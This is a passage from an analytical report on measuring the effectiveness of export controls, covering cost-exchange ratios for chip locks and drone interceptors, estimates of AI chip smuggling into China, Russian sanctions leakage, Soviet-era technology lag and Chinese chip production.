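The same comparison applies to a technical lock, such as a circuit that stops a chip from running certain programs. Suppose a bypass costs *B* to develop and *b* to apply to each chip. An adversary that unlocks *N* chips pays *B*/*N* + *b* per chip. If *B* is $5 million, *b* is $50 and *N* is 100,000, the development cost is $50 per chip and the total is $100. An adversary with only 1,000 chips would pay $5,050 per chip, so the lock may do little to deter a large buyer even if it deters a small one.

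Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the lock, adding $20 to the cost of each chip, and the adversary has to start again from scratch. Bypassing the new lock on another 100,000 chips costs the adversary $10 million. If the manufacturer could put the lock only on those chips, it would spend $2 million, and the cost-exchange ratio would be 5. But it seldom knows which chips will end up in the wrong hands. If it has to put the lock on all 2 million chips it sells, it spends $40 million and the ratio falls to 0.25. Nike-X had a similar weakness, since the United States would have had to defend hundreds of cities while the Soviets chose which to attack.

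A software update would be cheaper than a redesign, but it would work only on chips whose owners install it. An adversary that keeps its machines off the internet can refuse the update and keep using the old bypass.

The result changes again if people can copy the bypass. Once somebody has spent $5 million on a program that unlocks the chip, everyone else can use it without paying *B*, and if it installs itself, they pay almost no *b* either. *N* becomes the total number of chips unlocked by all users, so if they unlock 2 million chips, the development cost is $2.50 per chip. The developer might be a rival state, but if a hobbyist writes the program and gives it away, the adversary pays nothing.

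Giving each chip its own secret key can again make every chip expensive to unlock. Suppose extracting a key takes $2,000 of laboratory work. Unlocking 100,000 chips now costs $2,050 each, or $205 million in all. A bypass that requires replacing a soldered part on every circuit board has the same effect, because the labour must be repeated for each board. Unique keys help only if one chip's key reveals nothing about the others and no program can skip the check. If the manufacturer signs all its software with one master key, anyone who steals that key may be able to unlock every chip at once.

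Even a lock that costs $2,050 per chip to defeat may not deter an adversary. That adds about 7 percent to the cost of a $30,000 chip, which a military laboratory would probably pay. However strong the lock is, it cannot cost the adversary more than the cheapest alternative to defeating it, such as paying extra for smuggled chips that have no lock. A location check on exported chips would have the same limit.

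### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming graphics cards with a lock of this kind. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who earned coins by running calculations on graphics cards, were buying so many that video-game players struggled to find any. Nvidia added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half, to make the cards unattractive to miners without slowing down games.

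Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its driver software that lifted the limit on the first of these cards. It withdrew the driver, but users had already copied it. Later in 2021 developers of mining programs recovered much of the lost speed, and by the spring of 2022 essentially all of it. Miners only had to download the new software. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

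The limiter held completely for only a few months and partly for about a year. That could still have been useful, because the shortage was temporary and Nvidia only needed to make its cards less attractive to miners until it ended. But a card that mines at half speed can still be worth buying when the price of the currency is high, and miners could switch to currencies that the limiter did not detect. Nobody knows how many more players would have gone without cards if Nvidia had sold them unlocked, so we can't tell from how long the limiter held whether it served its purpose.

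### Drones and interceptors

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO fighter aircraft shot down some of them. Many were Gerberas, simple foam and plywood drones that press estimates put at around $10,000 each. An air-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars. If each drone takes one $400,000 missile, the cost-exchange ratio is 0.025, not counting the cost of flying the aircraft.

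By then Ukraine had begun using a cheaper method, shooting down Russian Shahed-type attack drones with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Published estimates put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. At $3,000 per interceptor and an assumed hit rate of one in three, destroying a Shahed costs $9,000 on average. The Shahed then costs 2.2 to 5.6 times as much as destroying it, which favours the defender. If a Shahed costs $35,000, the defender breaks even at about one hit in twelve.

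These sums leave out radars, crews and the interceptors stationed where no attack comes. Russia can also respond, for example by building faster drones that small interceptors can't catch. Such a drone might cost more, but the ratio would again favour Russia if the drone forced Ukraine to go back to expensive missiles. The assessor has to recalculate the ratio whenever either side changes its equipment.

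### When the ratio misleads

An assessment also has to compare the price of an interceptor with the harm it prevents. Firing a $400,000 missile at a $10,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a $5 million transformer and no cheaper weapon is within reach. The cost-exchange ratio shows which side will run short first if both keep spending, not whether a particular shot is worth taking. But even if each shot is worth taking, an attacker who can send hundreds of cheap drones may leave the defender with no missiles when a more dangerous weapon arrives.

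Whether a ratio is acceptable also depends on each side's budget. At a ratio of 0.5, the defender spends $2 for every $1 the attacker spends, so it can keep up if it has more than twice as much to spend. A rich country may reasonably accept that ratio against a poor one. But the budgets to compare are what each side is willing to spend on this contest, because a rich country with many other commitments can lose to a poor one that puts everything into a single programme.

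Some obstacles to a bypass, such as delay and legal risk, are hard to express in money. A bypass that costs $100 a chip could take nine months to develop, or depend on engineers who risk prison. A state that needs the chips next month can't use the bypass at any price, and a company with customers abroad may decide that the risk of exposure outweighs the savings. It is better to record these obstacles separately than to put a doubtful dollar value on them. Kent's trouble with the ruble shows how much a comparison can depend on the conversion, even when both sides are buying missiles.

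An unfavourable cost ratio matters less when the adversary can't expand its attack. In 1991, when Kent made his estimate about decoys, the United States was considering a defence against nuclear missiles from countries other than the Soviet Union. The Soviets could have overwhelmed a small defence by adding warheads, but a country with ten missiles and no factory to make more could not. If each of those missiles cost its owner $20 million and cost the United States $200 million to stop, the whole defence would cost $2 billion, which might still be worth it to save a city.

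## Measuring how much gets past the controls

A cost comparison can show whether an adversary could afford to get round a control, but not how often it does. For that, an assessor has to estimate leakage, the share of the denied good that the target still obtains by any route. Chinese users, for example, can get American AI chips from smugglers, buy them under licence, or rent time on chips in data centres abroad. Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers have to infer the size of the trade from indirect evidence.

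### Customs records

Most international sales leave two records, one at departure and one at arrival. Analysts call these mirror statistics, and a large gap between them can mean that a trader hid the goods from one customs office. Chip smugglers have more reason to deceive the country the chips leave than the one where they arrive. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But selling the restricted chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

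Epoch AI's page *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for servers, the computers that hold AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this pattern consistent with smuggling, though legitimate trade can also produce a gap.

An importing country usually records where a product originally came from, while an exporting country records where it is going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to Shanghai, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. Import values also usually include freight and insurance. Many servers contain no AI chips. American and Chinese figures for trade between the two countries also differ, and economists writing in Liberty Street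 Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attribute part of the gap to American under-recording of imports from China.

Mirror statistics can also miss smuggling. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that they had found 72 more in June, labeled "computer components". If the buyer repeats the false label on arrival, neither country records a server, so comparing their trade figures reveals no gap.

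Records from only one side of a trade are even harder to interpret. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the machines on to China, but Taiwan's export figures would be the same in either case.

### Contracts and court cases

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looks for individual transactions in public documents. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), it read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips worth about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder for American officials to spot.

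A contract is good evidence that someone bought a particular chip, but it may not show when the chip entered China. Some A100s on sale in 2025 could have arrived lawfully before the United States restricted that model in October 2022. A tender is weaker evidence because it only invites offers. One of C4ADS's examples is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University that had not yet led to a contract.

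The same caution applies to *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello 2026), a much larger search that covered more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The Wire China reports that military bodies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Some of those years came before the controls, and the requests don't show whether the chips were delivered. Buyers can also stop publishing tenders once they learn that Americans read them, so a falling count could mean less smuggling or more secrecy.

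Using shipping records, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A total this small can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers find one busy day. An earlier search by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060.

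Court cases describe much larger flows, partly because prosecutors can compel companies to hand over their records. In the biggest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of those servers in China, although Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion total went there.

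Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators discovered, often long after the chips moved, and many allegations remain unproven. The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for chip smuggling to China in 12 months. That total is a measure of performance, and it could rise while smuggling fell.

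### From known cases to a total

To estimate how much gets past the controls in total, researchers have to make assumptions about the cases nobody found. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

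One estimate of chip smuggling into China in 2024 covers two kinds of smuggler. Shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers, while cloud companies that serve as fronts buy large numbers directly from manufacturers and send some of them on. A computer repeatedly draws a value from a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of their orders, and the resulting totals form the estimate. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing capacity for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

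CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI covered a longer period and counted in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimate was that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

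To reach this figure, the institute began with a list of alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents and reduced it to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China. It then divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thought investigators had detected. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents on the list reached China and investigators detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. If they detected 25 percent, it would be 600,000, and if they detected 10 percent, it would be 1.5 million.

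Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The institute used a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 percent (though a footnote gives 10 to 60). Its list of cases also depends on very few events. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost nine tenths of it.

The other calculation multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, the institute assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

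The two results are fairly close, but the final range is probably too narrow. The institute averaged random draws from the two calculations, which lets their errors partly cancel. Errors cancel less when they share a source, and both calculations rely on some of the same press investigations. Agreement with outside estimates adds only limited support because those estimates also share sources. The dealer calculation follows CNAS's method, and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

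A researcher could also do without smuggling reports and subtract all known purchases from the chips that manufacturers sold. The remainder should include the smuggled chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of total sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chips among companies using their disclosures and analysts' estimates.

A small percentage error in a very large total can exceed the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That was only about 5 percent of the world total, but 1.5 times the median estimate for smuggling. Two weeks later Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to the ownership data, so the data can no longer serve as an independent check on that estimate.

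### A third of what?

Leakage can be below a third even if smuggled chips supply a third of China's compute, because leakage is measured against what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that they would have bought 4 million H100-equivalents of restricted chips. If they got 660,000 from smugglers, leakage by that route would be 16.5 percent, and the controls would have stopped the other 83.5 percent. Smuggled chips can make up a large share of China's compute because the controls, along with limited Chinese production, have kept the total small.

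The unit of measurement also affects the result. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies lawfully imported almost $18 billion of these chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. They count as only around 220,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so H100-equivalents understate its value for that work. CNAS estimated training and running separately, and its median estimate for smuggled chips was lower for running models, at 6 percent.

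### Millions and billions

C4ADS counted contracts and shipments worth about $15 million. At the price per H100-equivalent implied by the Super Micro case, Epoch AI's median estimate is worth about $12 billion, nearly 800 times as much. Both figures can be right because C4ADS searched only a small part of the possible records and counted only transactions whose documents named the chips. That method can miss purchases by private AI companies, which don't have to publish their contracts, and shipments that smugglers relabelled as tea or toys, as CNAS describes.

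A method that finds only small deals can miss most of the trade. The average shipment in the C4ADS count was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight H100s. The sales in the Super Micro case were worth more than 9,000 such shipments.

But the small count doesn't prove the large total, because researchers could have found the same $15 million if smugglers had moved only $100 million of chips. The better evidence for a total in the billions comes from the court cases and from reporters who have seen large contracts. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found at least $1 billion of shipments in three months, drawing on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals.

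### Megaspeed

The largest figure in C4ADS's September report is $4.6 billion, the value of all the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported between 2022 and 2025. Much of that hardware was in data centres outside China, but Tom's Hardware described the figure as the value of chips moving to China.

Press reports quoted by Epoch AI give a better starting point. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

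Raj's *Explained* reports that American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred.

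Megaspeed rejects the allegations and calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that the company had moved chips out of his country, although the trade ministry said it had not cleared Megaspeed of wrongdoing. While the case is open, an assessor should calculate leakage both with and without the alleged Megaspeed diversions. Leaving them out reduces the total on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

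### Licensed sales and rented chips

Officials should find lawful exports much easier to count than smuggled ones, though approved chips may not all be delivered. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on licences for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. An H200 does as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every approved chip, they would have added more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

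China has received very few of the approved chips. A Commerce Department official testified on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. It also reports that in July another Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and that Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The committee's data list several of the largest orders as "not shipped". The press accounts of the disclosure give no total for deliveries.

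Forecasts based on the licensing rules alone were a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies would buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies would be able to buy just under 1 million H200s. That figure was what the policy allowed, but China's government was discouraging companies from buying American chips.

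Estimates of smuggling leave out rented chips, because these stay outside China and renting them was generally lawful until November 2026. The Straits Times reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half ran only H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it would hold about 500,000 of them. The actual computing power could be much lower than this implies, because many of the machines are probably ordinary servers, or higher, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

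Including rented chips lowers the share of China's compute that comes from smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the supply from all sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), most of it from Chinese chip companies and rental abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would be a little under a quarter of that total instead of a third.

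### Russia after 2022

Researchers have better data on Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners restricted exports of electronics, bearings, machine tools and other goods that Russian arms factories need. They later published a common list of the 50 or so customs categories that mattered most. Many countries report their trade in these categories, so researchers could still track these goods after Russia stopped publishing detailed figures. Researchers also bought Russian customs records from commercial data suppliers.

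The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, used such records to track Russia's imports of what it calls battlefield goods. These imports fell steeply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered. In the first ten months of 2023 they came to about $8.8 billion, only about a tenth less than before the invasion. An assessment made in the summer of 2022 would have greatly overestimated how effective the controls proved to be.

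Much of the trade had moved to new routes through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours, including Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, had grown more than exports of other goods. This comparison helps to separate rerouting from a general increase in trade, which would have raised both. AI chips may also have been rerouted. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) describes trade data on a Mumbai pharmaceutical company that allegedly sent Nvidia chips to Russia.

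Russia also paid more. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices Chinese exporters charged in 2021 and 2024. For goods under Western controls, the average price rose by nearly 90 percent for Russian buyers and by less than 10 percent for buyers in other countries. Import values therefore exaggerate the recovery. If spending returns to 90 percent of its old level while prices rise by half, the buyer gets only 60 percent of the old quantity.

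Researchers calculate these average prices by dividing the value of the goods in a customs category by their weight or number. The averages can rise because Russia is buying better machines, or because traders overstate values to move money abroad. Comparing prices with those in other countries accounts for worldwide inflation but doesn't rule out these explanations.

### What a price premium shows

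Smuggled AI chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, though the markup varies by deal. One alleged smuggler sold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, while another alleged smuggler sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a premium of only 28 percent.

A lasting premium is good evidence that the controls restrict supply, since few buyers would pay double if they could get all the chips they wanted at the normal price. If smuggled chips that normally cost $12 billion sold for 1.5 to 2 times that amount, buyers paid an extra $6 billion to $12 billion. The cost to China as a whole is lower, because some of that money goes to Chinese dealers.

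The premium alone doesn't show how many chips got through, because that also depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response as elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the premium is 75 percent and only the higher price keeps buyers away. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, they would buy 76 percent of what they would have bought at the normal price, but with an elasticity of 2, they would buy only 33 percent.

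A fall in the premium is also ambiguous, because smuggling may have become easier or buyers may have found an alternative. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to drop, which could have lowered their price without any change in enforcement. Rental prices are just as hard to interpret. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. China may have had plenty of chips at the time, or fewer customers for them.

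Prices are more informative alongside quantities. If the black-market premium rises while the quantity smuggled falls, the controls are probably restricting supply more, but if both rise, demand is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and it attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle. A record of black-market prices over the same two years would help show whether smuggling had also become easier.

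## How much time denial buys, and whether it speeds up substitutes

Leakage estimates include only the chips that reach a country despite a control, so they miss any that the country learns to make in response. A country that can't buy a good has more reason to build factories for it, and those factories may eventually supply more than it would have imported. An assessor therefore has to estimate net delay, which is the time the target loses to denial minus the time it gains because denial spurs it to develop substitutes. If the target gains more time than it loses, net delay is negative and the control has helped it.

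### A worked example

Suppose a country imports 100 units of a good a year and makes 20, and its own output would grow by 40 percent a year without a control. A control cuts its imports to 30 units a year. Its factories now face little foreign competition, so their output grows by 80 percent a year instead. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Year | Annual supply, no control | Annual supply, control | Total to date, no control | Total to date, control |
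|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 50 | 120 | 50 |
| 1 | 128 | 66 | 248 | 116 |
| 2 | 139 | 95 | 387 | 211 |
| 3 | 155 | 147 | 542 | 357 |
| 4 | 177 | 240 | 719 | 597 |
| 5 | 208 | 408 | 926 | 1,005 |

Annual supply with the control in place overtakes annual supply without it in year 4, and cumulative supply does the same in year 5. For goods that buyers use up at once, such as fuel, annual supply matters more. Chips keep working for several years, so cumulative supply is a better guide to how much compute a country has, although it gives old chips too much weight.

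Whether the control succeeded depends on when the government needed the advantage. If it wanted the country to be weaker during a crisis it expected in year 2, the control succeeded, because the country had 211 units instead of 387. If it wanted a lead that would last ten years, leaving trade alone would have been better.

To separate the two parts of net delay, suppose the control cuts imports but home output still grows by only 40 percent a year. A country that needs 150 units a year would then reach that level in year 6, compared with year 3 without the control. If the control also makes home output grow faster, the country would get there in year 4. Denial adds three years and faster growth removes two, so the net delay is one year. A country that needs 200 units a year would get there in year 7 with the control alone, year 5 without the control, and year 4 with both the control and faster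 growth. Denial then adds two years and faster growth removes three, so the country gets there a year earlier than it would have without the control. Because the net delay depends on how many units the country needs, a claim that a control gained two years means little unless it gives that number.

The result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If home output under the control grows by 60 percent a year instead of 80, annual supply overtakes what it would have been without the control in year 5, and total supply does so in year 7. At 50 percent, this happens in years 6 and 9. At 40 percent, the control has no effect on home production, and the country permanently gets 70 fewer units a year than it would have without the control. Few forecasters could predict a new industry's growth rate to within ten percentage points.

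The example assumes that uncontrolled imports would have stayed at 100 units a year, which is unrealistic for AI chips because demand has grown so fast. If imports would also have grown by 40 percent a year, annual supply under the original control doesn't overtake the uncontrolled level until year 8. And if the government denies the country the machines its factories need, so that home output can't exceed 120 units a year, annual supply never overtakes that level.

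### The Soviet lag

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal body called CoCom. Despite that long record, American estimates of the Soviet lag disagree widely. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports two of them. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later studied papers from a Soviet defector and calculated that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, because the Soviets had bought and stolen so much Western technology.

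The CIA's 1986 estimate of eight to nine years differs from the Defense Department's figure for the same period by two to five years, as much as the whole lead that Mountain described. The agencies may have compared different things. For example, one may have used the best Soviet chip and the other the typical one. The department also had a reason to emphasise Soviet gains, because it wanted strict controls.

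These figures don't measure the delay that controls caused, because the Soviet Union would probably have lagged even without them. The CIA thought controls were only "possibly" a cause of the gap, while the economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress. Merton notes that in 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

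Soviet industry often failed to use the technology it did obtain. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and risked missing them if they stopped work to install new equipment. Lind and Mastanduno describe a chemical plant whose managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise. In 1985 the economist Morris Bornstein found that Western technology had brought only modest gains in productivity. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed poor installation, slow maintenance, quarrels between ministries and officials' fear that citizens would use computers against the state.

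The historian Chris Miller argues that the Soviet strategy of copying Western chips kept the country behind, because by the time the Soviets had reproduced a Western production plant, the industry had moved on. If he is right, a tighter embargo might have pushed Soviet engineers to design more chips of their own, though those chips might have been worse.

China is much better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese companies learned from foreign solar and battery makers and now supply about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and about 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. They treat this as a reason for pessimism about controls, but it affects both parts of net delay. Being denied a chip sets China back more than it would have set back the Soviet Union, because China would have made better use of it, but China is also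 more likely to make a substitute.

### The centrifuge argument

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope that a bomb needs. Governments have long restricted exports of such equipment as one way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that these restrictions no longer work because nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials.

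Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools improved, but managing a research programme remained hard. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this for internal political and bureaucratic reasons, and Kemp accepts that export controls can make such weaknesses worse. For most states, he would put more effort into changing the reasons they want a bomb.

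Kemp makes a strong case that controls can't stop a country permanently, but a weaker case that they can't delay it. A declassified study by Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant. But according to the National Security Archive, which published the study, Union Carbide also found that such a country would need help from more experienced ones to do so quickly. A control that withholds this help still delays the country. Kemp's evidence also comes from countries that started a programme, so it leaves out any that gave up the idea because they couldn't import the equipment.

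A state that wants a bomb needs only centrifuges as good as those of the 1960s, and once it can make them, denying it imports gains little. Chips are different because AI developers compete with rivals whose chips keep improving. If a Chinese company matches the H100 in the year that American developers move to chips several times as fast, it is still behind. But a control on chips can also fail in the way Kemp describes if the strategic goal depends on a fixed level of performance.

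### Chinese chip production in 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. The most advanced processes print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China can't buy. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips with an older type of machine. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC has made 5 nm chips the same way, but that a much smaller share of its chips work than at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader.

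SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of sales in China (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). In the previous quarter, its revenue was 36.1 percent higher than a year earlier and its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). Revenue is a poor measure of AI chip output because SMIC also makes many older kinds of chip. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026), consider the shortage of 7 nm capacity a more immediate problem for China than its ability to design chips.

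Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) puts Huawei's 2026 production target for one model, the Ascend 950PR, at 750,000 chips, and its expected AI chip revenue at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Jordamøn is a pseudonymous newsletter writer who gives no sources for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. Huawei has said the 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. Meeting the target would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

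Higher prices probably account for part of Huawei's extra revenue. If its average price rose by 20 percent, a 60 percent increase in revenue would mean it sold only a third more chips of the same kind. By September 2026 Huawei had raised the price of another model, the 950DT, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

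Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", systems that closely link many Ascend 910C chips (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). It has also brought the launch of its next chip forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, which suggests that Huawei's chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them.

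Huawei also estimates that it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, it gave no sales figures, and its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, conceded that each Ascend chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best and that demand exceeds supply. Nvidia can hardly sell its advanced chips in China, which makes outselling it there less impressive.

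Some of Huawei's output may depend on foreign parts. According to congressional testimony described in The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its Ascend 910 processors. An assessor should count these as leakage, because counting them as Chinese production would exaggerate how much the controls had spurred Chinese industry. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make this memory in volume, and that Huawei designs its own but doesn't disclose who manufactures it.

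### Doing more with less compute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The Cipher Brief describes its reasoning as close to that of OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 controls, so DeepSeek's engineers found ways to make better use of those links.

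DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which BIS didn't restrict until October 2023. R1 is therefore poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed, though many people took it as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek's reported training figure also leaves out the compute it spent on earlier experiments.

James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less. A follower with less compute can therefore still reach the leader's present level, but later. Suppose the compute needed for a given level halves every *h* months and the leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower. If both use the same methods and the follower's compute stays constant, the follower arrives about *h* × log₂ *r* months later. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that *h* was about eight months for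 language models, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would be about 16 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 27 months behind.

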